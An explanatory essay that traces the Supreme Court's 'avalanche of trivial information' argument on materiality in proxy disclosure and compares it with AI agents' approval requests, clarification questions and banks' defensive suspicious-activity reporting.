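# The "avalanche of trivial information" argument, from shareholder disclosure to AI agents' requests for approval

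## What do a shareholder and the user of an AI agent have in common?

The "avalanche of trivial information" argument comes from American securities law, the rules on what companies must tell their investors. According to the argument, if the law punishes managers for leaving out anything an investor might conceivably care about, managers will protect themselves by reporting everything, and investors will make worse decisions because they cannot find the few facts that matter. The U.S. Supreme Court used it in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976) to reject a very broad duty of disclosure. Users of AI agents now face what looks like the same problem. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a user, such as running commands, sending messages or spending money. Many agents stop to ask permission before they act, and a user who receives enough of these requests may begin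 to approve them without reading. The similarity can't be assumed, though, because managers and software differ in many ways, and the Court's reasoning depends on claims about human behaviour that could be false.

A shareholder and the user of an AI agent both rely on another party that acts for them, knows more than they do, and must decide what to tell or ask them. Lawyers call the party that acts the agent and the one who benefits the principal. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), an influential summary of the common law, defines agency as a relationship in which both sides agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Economists use the terms more loosely, for almost any delegation in which the two sides have different aims or different information. Their standard example is managers and shareholders. The economists'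 sense is enough here because it does not depend on whether software can agree to anything.

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies the law and economics of agency to AI agents, starting with the information gap between principal and agent. An employer cannot be sure beforehand how competent a job candidate is, and may not be able to tell afterwards how well the work went. Watching every step would close the gap, but it would take up the time that delegating was meant to save. The law partly addresses the gap by requiring disclosure. Under the Restatement, as Kolt quotes it, an agent must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the principal would want or that are material to the agent's duties. Kolt then imagines a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The example raises the question of whether the agent must get the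 user's consent along the way, and if so, when and how often.

### The merger vote

Shareholders own a company but do not run it. They vote on a few large matters, and most vote in advance rather than travel to the meeting. *Annual Meetings and Proxy Requirements* (2024), a guide from the US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), explains that management asks shareholders to return a "proxy card", which gives it authority to vote their shares. With this request, management must send a proxy statement, which describes the matters up for a vote. Besides the yearly meeting, companies hold special meetings for important and urgent business, such as a proposed merger, an example given in *Prepping for Proxy Season*, a primer from FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator.

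Suppose the managers of a small manufacturer recommend that shareholders accept a larger rival's offer of $20 a share. The managers negotiated the deal and know nearly everything about it, while most shareholders know little beyond what they read in the proxy statement. If the buyer has promised the chief executive a well-paid job after the merger, a shareholder would want to know, because the job may be part of why the chief executive likes the price. The address of the buyer's third warehouse is also a fact about the merger, but knowing it would change hardly anyone's vote.

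Securities lawyers would call the promised job a material fact. The SEC's rule on proxy statements forbids misstating a material fact, or omitting one where the omission misleads. Under the test the Supreme Court adopted in 1976, a fact is material if it is substantially likely that a reasonable shareholder would think it important when voting.

"Omitting" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a similarly worded rule on buying and selling securities. A Macquarie subsidiary stored a heavy fuel oil containing about 3% sulphur. The United Nations' shipping body had decided to cap sulphur in ships' fuel at 0.5% by 2020, and Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. When the company later announced that its customers had contracted for less storage, its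 share price fell 41%, and an investor sued. The Court unanimously held that investors cannot sue under that rule over a pure omission, meaning silence that makes nothing else misleading. They can sue over a half-truth, a statement that is accurate as far as it goes but leaves out a critical qualification. In the merger example, "the board bargained hard for the best price" would be a half-truth if the document left out the chief executive's new job.

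Other provisions punish silence alone. A company that registers securities for sale is liable if it leaves out a material fact the law requires it to state, and the SEC can enforce its own disclosure requirements. So "punished for silence" is shorthand for several rules, some stricter than others.

### The request to run a command

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines AI agents as systems that combine a large language model with other software so that the model can use external tools. Programmers were among the first to adopt them in large numbers. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 31% of developers reported using AI agents, and a smaller follow-up in April 2026 in which 59% did. It also describes a typical interaction in which the agent stops midway through a task to ask whether it may run a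 shell command, and the developer says yes or no.

A shell command is a line of text that makes a computer do something, such as list the files in a folder, start a program or delete a directory. An approval request is a pause in which the agent asks the user to allow or refuse one such action. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, gives an example in its documentation. The user sees the description "Run the test suite" and the command `npm test`, which runs a project's own checks on its code, followed by the question "Do you want to proceed?" The user can answer no, yes, yes with no further questions about commands that begin with `npm test`, or yes with a switch to "auto mode", in which a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place. Commands that only read, such as `ls`, which lists files, normally run without a request.

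The "don't ask again" answer has an old counterpart in agency law. The American Law Institute's rules let a principal consent to a single act, or to acts of a specified type that are likely to come up in the ordinary course of the work. An agent who seeks consent to an otherwise disloyal act must disclose all material facts, unless the principal has made clear that it already knows them or doesn't want to know them.

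The program around the model, not the model itself, enforces the permission rules. In its manual setting, Claude Code stops at `npm test` because the command is outside the set that may run freely. This doesn't require the model to assess whether the user would care. A clarification question, such as "which year do you mean?", comes from the model itself when it lacks a piece of information. Both kinds of request take up the user's attention.

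### Two ways to get the threshold wrong

Any duty to report or to ask needs a threshold of importance above which the company must disclose or the agent must ask. Any threshold can lead to two kinds of error. The company or agent may stay silent about something important, so that the shareholder votes without hearing of the chief executive's new job, or the user loses a folder they needed because the agent deleted it. The company may also disclose something trivial, like the warehouse address, or the agent may ask for the tenth time to run the same harmless tests.

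An agent that doesn't ask questions can waste a lot of work, even when its mistakes can be undone. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gives the example of an agent that prepares a quarterly report and spends 30 actions on the wrong table because it assumed calendar quarters when the user meant fiscal ones. A question at the second step would have prevented all of that wasted work. But each question interrupts the user, who may have other things to do.

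In Claude Code, the threshold for asking the user's approval varies widely by setting. In the manual setting, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. A looser setting allows file edits without asking. The loosest allows almost everything, and Anthropic recommends it only for isolated machines. On several of Anthropic's plans, sessions now start by default in auto mode, where a second model does most of the reviewing. These settings sort actions largely by kind, which is only a rough guide to importance, since a file edit may correct a spelling mistake or change how a shop charges its customers.

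Lowering a threshold means that fewer important things go unmentioned but more trivial ones get through, and raising it does the reverse. This trade-off is strict only if the ability to tell the two apart stays the same. Better sorting reduces both errors, but when sorting is poor a user can suffer from both at once, as seems to happen with many agents' clarification questions. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for different kinds of users, the agents asked 609 such questions. Only 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out, while 53% concerned something the user had already stated and 23% had nothing to do with any requirement. Yet most models hardly ever asked questions on the information-seeking tasks, where users left out the most. Telling these agents to ask more or less often would do little to improve what they ask about.

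An agent can also search for the answer before asking the user. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models that choice mathematically. For an agent that has finished everything else and still lacks one piece of information, the best policy depends on how many searches have failed, and two cut-off points determine whether it should search again or ask. An agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask sooner, since the user can answer while the work continues, but this demands more of the user. Someone who supervises several agents could therefore get many questions even if each agent chooses sensibly when to ask.

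### The two steps of the argument

The Court warned in one sentence that fear of liability may lead managers to "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information", and that this does not help anyone decide well. These are two separate factual claims, and the Court cited no study there for either.

The first claim is that people report too much when they are punished for leaving information out but not for including trivia. Managers are also liable for false statements, but on this account they face no comparable penalty for true statements that are pointless. A manager who is unsure whether a fact matters therefore risks a lawsuit by omitting it and risks little by including it. This is defensive reporting, which means reporting something to avoid blame for silence, whether or not it is useful to the reader.

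The second claim is that a reader given too much information makes worse decisions. For the claim to be true, the shareholder has to vote less wisely, or the user has to approve something they would have refused if the list of requests had been shorter. It isn't enough that the reader is bored or takes longer. Reporting that has this effect on decisions is over-disclosure, meaning it includes so much material of little importance that the reader is worse informed.

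The argument needs both claims to be true. Fear of blame might not make managers report too much, perhaps because they also dislike giving information to competitors, or because they copy last year's document whatever the law requires. A lower threshold would then cause no avalanche, and shareholders might gain a few useful facts. Or the avalanche might come but readers might cope with it by skimming, searching for the word "merger", or relying on professional analysts. The extra pages would then cost money to produce but would not make the vote worse. Even if both claims are true, a lower threshold also brings in some facts worth having, so the argument holds only if the lost attention does more harm than those facts do good.

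For AI agents, the claim about readers can be true even when the claim about fear of blame is not, a possibility the Court had no reason to consider. A fixed rule that stops every command of a certain kind for approval can overwhelm a user with requests even if nobody involved fears blame. That would be reason enough to ask less often, but the remedy would be to rewrite the rule. Changing who bears the blame would help only if blame had caused the excess requests, either because the company that wrote the rule feared it or because it was built into the model's training.

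### Number, length and importance

"Too much information" can mean that there are too many items, that each is too long, or that each matters too little. People who complain of overload often fail to distinguish these problems, and evidence about one does not settle the others.

The shareholder in the merger example receives one document and makes one decision, so the burden is the document's length. An agent's user receives many requests, and the burden is their number. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in commercial products consist of a raw command on a single line, the format that gives the user the least information. Proof that long annual reports confuse investors would therefore not show that a user stops reading at the fiftieth one-line request, nor would proof about the user show much about annual reports.

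A short item can also be an important one. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`. It looks routine, but a user who approves it allows whatever code the script contains. A longer request that described the script's effects on the user's files would be more useful. Reading the finished program may not help. Wu and colleagues point out that a command can delete data and a file read can expose secrets without leaving a trace in the code the agent delivers.

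Attempts to reduce one of these quantities often increase another. Some products ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of each step, which means fewer requests but more to read in each. "Don't ask again" also reduces the number of requests, but a single keystroke then approves later actions as well. A company told to shorten its proxy statement could comply by cutting the one sentence about the chief executive's job.

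Importance is the hardest of the three to measure, because it depends on who is reading. Securities law deals with this by using a single standard, based on what a "reasonable shareholder" would consider important. A standard based on a single imagined user may work less well for agents. Michael and Roesner consider a rule that blocks an agent from sending passport details to any website except those of recognised airlines. The rule would frustrate a traveller who books through a small specialist agency, and it would still let the agent send an airline the details of someone who never wants to share them.

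## Why did the Supreme Court reject "might consider important"?

A dispute over a 1969 proxy statement led the U.S. Supreme Court to decide what a "reasonable shareholder" needs to know. In February of that year, National Industries bought 34% of TSC Industries' voting shares from TSC's founder, Charles Schmidt, and his family. Schmidt and his son left TSC's board, and National's nominees came to hold five of its ten seats. National's chief executive, Stanley Yarmuth, became chairman of the TSC board, and National's executive vice president, Charles Simonelli, became chairman of TSC's executive committee.

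In October the board approved a plan to sell everything TSC owned to National and close TSC down. In exchange, TSC's shareholders would get National preferred stock, which usually has first claim on dividends, and National warrants. Each warrant gave its holder the right to buy one share of National's common stock for $21.40 until October 1978. In November the two companies sent out an 80-page joint proxy statement recommending the deal, and the shareholders approved it.

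Northway, Inc., which a retired businessman had set up to hold his investments, owned 200 TSC shares worth about $2,500. It sued the afternoon before the shareholders' meeting, alleging that National and the directors it dominated had conspired to sell TSC too cheaply. According to the companies' lawyer, two and a half years of gathering evidence turned up no fraud. Northway then focused on what the proxy statement had left out.

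### The missing facts

Some of the missing facts concerned National's power over TSC. The proxy statement disclosed the 34% stake, named the five National nominees and gave their jobs at National. It didn't mention that Yarmuth and Simonelli held the two chairmanships at TSC, or that both companies had told the SEC that National "may be deemed" TSC's parent, meaning a company that controls another. Northway argued that shareholders were relying on TSC's board to bargain with National for a good price, so they needed to know whether National was in effect bargaining with itself.

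The proxy statement also left out facts about the value of the offer. It reported that an investment bank, Hornblower & Weeks-Hemphill, Noyes, considered the terms fair, partly because TSC's shareholders would receive a "substantial premium" over the market price. It didn't mention a later letter in which the bank valued National's warrants well below their market price. It also omitted large purchases of National's common stock by Madison Fund, a mutual fund with close ties to National. Madison's president received $12,000 a year from National for being available one day a month, and National's chairman sat on Madison's board. Between the Schmidt sale and the proxy statement, National and Madison together accounted for 8.5% of all reported trades in National's common stock. Northway thought shareholders should have been able to ask whether the two were propping up the price of the securities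 on offer.

Northway asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. A judge can grant it on materiality only when an omitted fact is so obviously important that reasonable people could not disagree. The trial judge refused. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, reversed that decision in *Northway, Inc. v. TSC Industries, Inc.* (1975) and held that all of these omissions were material as a matter of law.

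To reach that result, the appeals judges had to choose between two phrases in an earlier ruling. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mills v. Electric Auto-Lite Co.* (1970) concerned directors who had recommended a merger without disclosing that the other company controlled them and had nominated them all. The Court held that shareholders who prove a material omission do not also have to prove that it decided the vote. In explaining this, it described a material defect both as one that a reasonable shareholder "might" have considered important and as one with a "significant propensity to affect the voting process". These descriptions can lead to different results, because a fact may decide how a handful of shareholders vote and still have little effect on the vote as a whole.

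The Seventh Circuit chose "might". It reasoned that the rule on proxy statements exists to prevent harm, and that companies would undermine it if they could leave out facts capable of influencing a reasonable shareholder. The judges also worried that if shareholders had to show that a fact would probably have mattered, they would in practice have to produce evidence that its omission had affected people, which *Mills* had just excused them from doing. The judges expected the word "reasonable" to keep out trivia.

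Even the court that adopted the "might" standard did not think it made every odd fact material. Only four of TSC's ten directors had voted for the sale. Three National nominees at the meeting abstained on their lawyers' advice, and a fourth director abstained because he had recently sold his own TSC stock to National. Northway wanted the omission of these facts treated as material too. The judges agreed that the vote was highly unusual, but they thought reasonable people could disagree about whether a shareholder might consider it important, so they left the question for trial.

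### How big was the premium?

The bank's letter is the omission that is easiest to put numbers on. The premium is the difference between the value of the National securities and the value of the TSC shares that a shareholder would give up for them. The proxy statement printed closing prices for November 7, five days before it went out, so anyone could work out the premium. A TSC preferred share closed at $12. In exchange its owner would get 0.6 of a National preferred share, at $16.625 a share, and one warrant, at $5.25:

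0.6 × $16.625 + $5.25 = $15.23

That is $3.23 more than the share's market price, a premium of 27%. The holder of a TSC common share, which closed at $13.25, would receive half a National preferred share and one and a half warrants, together worth $16.19, a premium of 22%.

In its letter, the bank valued the warrants at about $3.50 each. About 487,000 were already trading, and the deal would add some 2.6 million more, which was likely to push the price down. At $3.50 per warrant, the premium falls to $1.48, or 12%, on the preferred shares and to 31 cents, or 2%, on the common shares, which brought more warrants. The Seventh Circuit found this decisive because the companies had received both good and bad news from the bank and had published only the good news.

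The companies replied that the premium should be measured from October, because they had set the terms of the exchange on October 9, when TSC's shares were cheaper. They suggested that TSC's share price then rose because word of the favourable terms got out. If so, the November price already included part of the premium, and measuring from it understates the offer's generosity. At October prices, the premium was 19% on the preferred shares and 14% on the common, even with the warrants valued at $3.50.

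| Date of market prices | Value of one warrant | TSC preferred share | TSC common share |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 7 | $5.25 | $15.23 for a $12.00 share (27%) | $16.19 for a $13.25 share (22%) |
| November 7 | $3.50 | $13.48 for a $12.00 share (12%) | $13.56 for a $13.25 share (2%) |
| October 9 | $3.50 | $13.10 for an $11.00 share (19%) | $13.25 for an $11.63 share (14%) |

The Supreme Court would not say that premiums of 19% and 14% were not "substantial". It still saw a problem, because a shareholder who used the November table would have expected 27% or 22%. But Northway could win without a trial only if it was beyond argument both that the proxy statement led shareholders to make that calculation and that the gap between the two sets of figures was material. The Court thought a jury, or a judge hearing the evidence, should decide both points.

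The Court also doubted that the letter was bad news. Its author, Blancke Noyes, was a partner in the bank and a director of TSC. He had already told TSC's board in October that the warrants would probably fall in price, and had called the offer fair anyway. This helps show that the bank hadn't changed its mind, but it is a weaker reason for not telling the shareholders, who had not been at the board meeting. At oral argument in March 1976, Northway's lawyer said that the warrants did drop, to $3.50.

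### From "might" to "would"

Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote the opinion, and every participating justice joined it. He began with the arguments for the shareholders. The purpose of the proxy rule, he wrote, is to let shareholders make an informed choice, and a deal that turns out to be fair does not make up for a choice made in ignorance. Ideally a court would find out whether the shareholders would have rejected the deal had they known the missing fact, but nobody can establish that with certainty afterwards. Because managers control what goes into a proxy statement, and the rule exists to protect shareholders, Marshall concluded that courts should resolve such doubts in the shareholders' favour. The Seventh Circuit had said much the same.

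Marshall then argued that some facts matter so little that requiring companies to disclose them may do more harm than good. If the threshold is too low, companies and their managers may have to pay damages for leaving out something insignificant. To avoid that liability, managers may bury shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information.

Unlike the avalanche argument, the objection to damages for insignificant omissions does not depend on how managers write or how shareholders read. It would be unfair to make a company pay for leaving out a triviality even if managers never padded documents and shareholders read every page. *Mills* had made this objection more pressing. Shareholders no longer had to show that an omission changed the vote, and the Court had not yet decided how much fault they had to prove, so liability depended heavily on what "material" meant. Marshall did not say whether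 the unfairness would have been reason enough to reject "might" if the prediction about the avalanche were wrong, but it may well have been.

Marshall took his objection to the word "might" from *Gerstle v. Gamble-Skogmo, Inc.* (1973), a decision by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. Skogmo, a retailer, had merged a billboard company it controlled into itself. The billboard company's other shareholders complained that the proxy statement had said too little about the large profits Skogmo expected from selling the remaining billboard businesses. An internal report had put those profits at about $19.9 million after tax. Judge Henry Friendly wrote in the opinion that "might" was "too suggestive of mere possibility, however unlikely". Almost any true statement about a merger could conceivably interest some sensible person, so a manager who has to include whatever might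 be important has little basis for leaving anything out.

The "would" standard replaces that possibility with a substantial likelihood, but it is still much easier for shareholders to meet than the test the companies wanted. Northway's lawyer read out a passage from their brief proposing that a missing fact should count only if it almost certainly would have turned the vote the other way. Marshall instead required the fact to have "actual significance" in the shareholder's deliberations, which it can have without changing the outcome. For example, the buyer's promise of a job to the chief executive is material even though a shareholder who learns of it may think hard about it and still vote for the merger because $20 a share is a good price.

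Marshall also put the standard another way, saying that the missing fact must be one that a reasonable investor would have seen as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. A fact's importance therefore depends on what shareholders already know. For example, the proxy statement omitted the two chairmanships but prominently disclosed that National owned 34% of TSC, that nobody else owned more than 10%, and that half the directors were National's nominees. A shareholder who had read this already knew that National had influence over TSC, so the Court thought reasonable people could disagree about how much the chairmanships added.

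The Court took a similar view of the statements that National might be TSC's parent. Nobody had established that National controlled TSC, so the proxy statement would have needed to add that the companies denied it or did not know. With that qualification, the statements would not have told shareholders much.

The Seventh Circuit had found a "vast difference" between the same disclosures with and without the chairmanships. It accepted that people familiar with how companies work might have inferred National's influence from what the document contained, but it thought unsophisticated shareholders were entitled to the full picture too. The two courts partly disagreed about how much a reasonable shareholder can work out alone, and choosing between "might" and "would" doesn't settle that question.

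The total mix test can also leave important information unreported. In *Too Big to Disclose*, Georgiev (2017) argues that the materiality standard, meant partly to keep companies from disclosing too much, misses some important information at the largest companies. A loss that would alarm a small manufacturer's investors may be tiny compared with a very large company's profits.

### Facts that only suggest something

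Under footnote 15 of the opinion, managers can't leave out facts just because they are inconclusive. If the proxy statement had omitted National's 34% stake and its five nominees on the board, the Court would have found it misleading as a matter of law, with no need for a trial, even if nobody could be sure that National controlled TSC. The people preparing the document were unsure who was in control, and the Court would not let them settle the doubt by omitting facts that pointed so plainly to National. Even without control, National had some influence, and shareholders would obviously care about that.

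The Court reached a different result on the stock purchases by National and Madison. The Seventh Circuit had found that the purchases suggested manipulation of the share price without proving it, and had held that shareholders were entitled to judge the facts for themselves. Marshall objected that this would make a company liable for hiding signs of manipulation even when its officers knew there had been no manipulation. If National and Madison had each bought for ordinary reasons, the purchases had no bearing on whether the market prices were reliable, and omitting them misled nobody. Northway would first have to show actual manipulation, though it could use the purchases as evidence. The Court added that the SEC could write a rule requiring companies to report such purchases in every case.

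The two examples differ because National had real influence over TSC whether or not it controlled the company, while the manipulation might never have happened. The distinction is sensible for a court that has heard the evidence, but it is harder on shareholders, who have to vote before anyone has investigated.

### A prediction without evidence

Marshall offered no evidence for the avalanche. A footnote in the opinion records that another appeals court, the Third Circuit, had already applied the "might" standard in 1972 and 1973, but the Court did not ask whether proxy statements had become longer as a result. That would have been difficult to test anyway, because a company's shareholders may live all over the country and sue in different courts. The idea was at least familiar. Six months before the ruling, in *The Slippery Slope of Materiality*, SEC commissioner Sommer (1975) had told a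 conference of lawyers that fear of omitting something was already making proxy statements longer. However, Sommer blamed the vagueness of materiality as a whole, and the "would" standard is vague too.

It is also uncertain how much "would" differs from "might". Friendly had thought the difference small, perhaps even "gossamer". Northway's lawyer also called it "gossamer" at oral argument. He told the justices that he could accept "would", provided it did not mean a trial about probabilities, because he believed Northway would win either way. If the difference is that small, a manager deciding what to put in a proxy statement may never notice it, and changing the word will not keep out much trivia. The Seventh Circuit thought the difference was real, because "would" brings in probability, and Marshall's phrase "substantial likelihood" makes it larger. But the prediction depends on whether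 managers and their lawyers would act on the difference.

The SEC and the Court agreed on the wording of the standard but disagreed about whether Northway had already won. Marshall gave the SEC's support for the standard some weight because Congress had put the SEC in charge of the proxy rules. But the SEC also urged the Court to uphold the Seventh Circuit's judgment. At the argument, one justice remarked that, in the SEC's view, Northway should win under any test, including the SEC's own. The companies' lawyer complained that none of his colleagues could make sense of the SEC's test.

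The Seventh Circuit also worried about burying shareholders in information. The proxy statement reported National's purchases of about 80,000 of its own shares in a table on page 63, with a note at the bottom of page 69. The appeals judges found this disclosure inadequate because, in their view, the companies could not draw attention to market prices near the front of the document and then hide facts bearing on those prices in "a barrage of statistics and footnotes fifty pages later". They relied on an earlier decision of their court that required a board to emphasize facts against its recommendation about as much as the recommendation itself.

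A rule about emphasis keeps important facts from being buried without raising the threshold for disclosure. The trivia can stay in the back pages as long as the chief executive's new job is at the front. The rule has limits, since a company can't put everything at the front and somebody still has to decide what belongs there. But it is another way to spare readers the avalanche. Marshall's opinion mentions the table on National's purchases in a footnote but does not discuss this alternative.

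The Supreme Court held only that Northway was not entitled to win without a trial; it did not clear the companies. On December 3, 1976, the Seventh Circuit sent the case back for further proceedings in *Northway, Inc. v. TSC Industries, Inc.*

### Later limits

Lawyers soon tried to use the fear of an avalanche to justify withholding news that investors plainly wanted. The U.S. Supreme Court considered one such attempt in *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988). In September 1976, Basic's directors and officers began meeting representatives of another company, Combustion Engineering, about a possible merger. During 1977 and 1978, Basic publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger. In December 1978, its board accepted Combustion's offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold after the first denial sued, saying that the denials had kept the price artificially low.

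Former Basic shareholders sued the company under Rule 10b-5, which covers buying and selling securities and was also at issue in *Macquarie*. The Court formally extended the "would" standard to that rule and repeated the warning about trivial information. Basic argued that merger talks should not count as material until the companies had agreed on price and structure. Lower courts had defended this cut-off partly by citing *TSC*. They reasoned that early talks often collapse, so news of them could overwhelm investors or give them false hope.

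The Court rejected this argument. Quoting a later Seventh Circuit opinion, it said that the argument "assumes that investors are nitwits" who cannot understand that a merger may fall through. It added that Congress had chosen disclosure over "paternalistic withholding of accurate information". Marshall, who had written the avalanche passage twelve years earlier, joined the opinion.

*Basic* thus separates useless information from merely uncertain information. For an event that may never happen, the Court weighed how likely it is against how much it would matter to the company. A one-in-five chance that a buyer will pay double the current share price matters more to an investor than the near-certain closure of one small office. Friendly had made the same point about small companies. He reasoned that a takeover is the most important event possible for such a company because it ends the company's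 existence, so talks can become material early even though most fail. The "substantial likelihood" in the "would" standard is therefore the likelihood that a reasonable investor would care about the news, even if the event itself is quite improbable.

The decision did not require companies to announce every merger discussion. Basic had made false statements, and the Court stressed that the case concerned their accuracy, not the timing of disclosure.

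*Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011) followed the same pattern. Investors alleged that Matrixx had concealed reports of people losing their sense of smell after using its cold remedy, Zicam. Matrixx argued that such reports could not be material unless there were enough of them to be statistically significant. The Court rejected that cut-off and let the suit go ahead. The law firm Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Gives Guidance on Materiality Standard Under Federal Securities Laws* summarises the ruling as saying that materiality depends on context, and that courts have to balance giving investors significant information against burying them in an avalanche of trivia.

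SIFMA (2017), the securities industry's trade association, argued alongside others that the Court had consistently refused to read Rule 10b-5 so broadly that companies would flood investors with trivia. Their brief to the Court concerned the issue it later decided in *Macquarie*. The claim is only partly true of *Basic* and *Matrixx*. In both cases, the Court repeated the warning about an avalanche but rejected the limit on materiality that the company had proposed.

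In *Basic*, the Court conceded that a bright-line rule would be easier for managers to follow, but it objected that any rule that makes a single fact decisive will cover too much or too little. Managers must therefore use their judgment, and they cannot be sure how a court will apply the standard years later. A manager who feared that "might" was too open-ended could have much the same fear about "substantial likelihood", and might still disclose a doubtful fact to be safe.

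## Why does someone who fears blame report too much?

The Court predicted that managers who fear liability will report too much, and a simple calculation shows why they might. A manager who comes across a doubtful fact can report it, which takes time and legal advice, or leave it out and risk a penalty if it turns out to matter. A manager who looks only at these costs will report the fact when

chance that the fact matters × penalty for silence > cost of reporting

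The manager therefore reports any fact whose chance of mattering exceeds the cost of reporting it divided by the penalty. If reporting a fact costs $100 and the penalty is $1,000, that threshold is 10%. A penalty of $100,000 lowers it to 0.1%.

Suppose a company has 1,000 doubtful facts. Ten have a 20% chance of mattering, 90 have a 2% chance and 900 have a 0.2% chance. If silence about an important fact always brings the penalty, the manager's choices look like this:

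| Penalty for silence | Threshold | Facts reported | Important facts among them, on average | Share that matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10% | 10 | 2 | 1 in 5 |
| $10,000 | 1% | 100 | 3.8 | 1 in 26 |
| $100,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 5.6 | 1 in 179 |

Under the highest penalty, the manager reports between five and six important facts instead of two. But the reader has to find them among 990 additional items, and the manager doesn't count the time this takes when deciding what to report.

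The choice between "might" and "would" changes the manager's chance of being penalized for silence, not the size of the penalty. Under "might", more facts count as material, so leaving out a doubtful fact is riskier and the manager reports more of them. Over-reporting also requires uncertainty, because a manager who knew exactly which facts a court would call material could report only those, however large the penalty. It also depends on the burden of reporting another fact, which may be close to zero when the document already runs to 80 pages. Reporting may even benefit the manager where the law rewards a generic warning, as it does in the lists of "risk factors" in company filings.

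### Banks that cry wolf

Banks face a similar choice when they notice something odd about a customer's money. In the United States, they must file a suspicious activity report if they suspect money laundering, which usually means moving criminal proceeds to hide their source. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, for investigators to use. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) uses a mathematical model of this system to show how large fines can make the reports useless.

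Banks report every cash transaction above $10,000, but criminals can evade that rule by splitting up large deposits. The government therefore added suspicious activity reports in 1996 and deliberately left the word "suspicious" vague. It can fine a bank heavily for failing to report a transfer that turns out to be money laundering. AmSouth Bank, for example, paid $50 million. A bank faces no penalty for reporting an innocent customer. One such customer was Bob Dole, the former Senate majority leader.

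In the model, a bank handles a transfer that may be money laundering. The bank can pay to check the transfer, which gives it an alarming or reassuring clue that is usually right. It then decides whether to file a report. The government learns only whether the bank filed, not the clue, and decides how hard to investigate. If the government catches a launderer whom the bank did not report, it fines the bank.

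Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of every 100 transfers are money laundering and that the clue is right 90% of the time. On average, 18 transfers look alarming, of which nine are money laundering, and 82 look reassuring, of which one is. If the bank reports only the alarming transfers, the government can concentrate on them. If it uncovers the truth about 82% of the reported transfers and 2% of the others, it catches, on average, more than seven of the ten laundering transfers.

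If the bank doesn't report a reassuring transfer, there is a 1 in 82 chance that the transfer is laundering and, if it is, a 1 in 50 chance that the government finds out, so the chance of a fine is 1 in 4,100. If a report costs $100, the bank will stay silent about these transfers as long as the fine is below $410,000. Above that, it is cheaper to report all 100 transfers. The government still finds out the truth about roughly 16 transfers, as it did before, but it now has to choose them at random, so it catches fewer than two of the ten launderers, the same as it would with no reports.

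Fines can also be too small. If looking into each transfer costs the bank $90, a fine below $60,000 won't persuade it to look. As fines increase from zero, prosecutions therefore rise at first and later fall back to their starting level, a pattern Takáts calls the "information Laffer curve".

Cheaper reporting makes the problem worse. Suppose software cuts the cost of a report from $100 to $10. Any fine above $41,000 now makes the bank report everything, but the bank won't look into transfers unless the fine is at least $51,000, so no fine will produce useful reports. Takáts therefore suggests charging banks a fee for each report, so that they take account of how each new report dilutes the others. The government could return the money to the banks as a group.

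The model depends heavily on the assumption that a report is a yes or no. If the bank could credibly tell the government that one transfer had an even chance of being money laundering and another a 1 in 82 chance, reporting both would do little harm, because the government could sort them. Takáts assumes that a short report can't convey everything the bank knows, and that nobody can reconstruct later what the clue looked like at the time.

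### Did American banks behave this way?

Takáts compared the model with American data from the years after 1996. FinCEN's fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of suspicious activity reports that banks filed annually grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Yet federal prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the amount of laundering hardly changed. FinCEN warned in 2005 that banks were coming to believe they could avoid trouble by filing more reports, "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

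FinCEN's warning is direct evidence of defensive reporting, at least in the view of the agency that receives the reports. The prosecution figures are weaker evidence, because prosecutions began to fall three years before FinCEN imposed its first fine, although fines from other sources were already rising. Prosecutors may also have had other priorities, and a national total doesn't show whether those priorities or an excess of reports caused the decline.

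A closer test comes from Italy, where Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, compared banks' reports before and after inspections by the authorities. Banks filed more reports after an inspection, especially when the authorities then took action. This supports the claim that people report more when they fear blame. But the banks didn't add only low-quality reports, contrary to what the crying-wolf theory would suggest. Perhaps the pressure on them was still low enough for additional reports to be useful. Economists are still studying the question. *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) says that worry about useless reports led American and European policy to shift from fixed rules towards judgments about risk.

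U.S. financial institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). They filed fewer than 700,000 in 2004, though part of the growth since the 1990s came from requiring businesses such as casinos to report too. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN imposed penalties totaling more than $1.3 billion in three cases.

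Some of these reports are useful. About one in ten of the criminal investigations that the US tax authority opened in fiscal 2025 began with a suspicious activity report. In a survey of about 1,400 users of the data, 91% called it valuable, although FinCEN cautions that low response rates may limit what the survey can show. These figures don't show how many of the 4.8 million reports anyone needed. The subjects of five FBI programmes appeared in about 20,000 of them, or 0.4%, but other agencies use the reports too, and a report may become useful years later.

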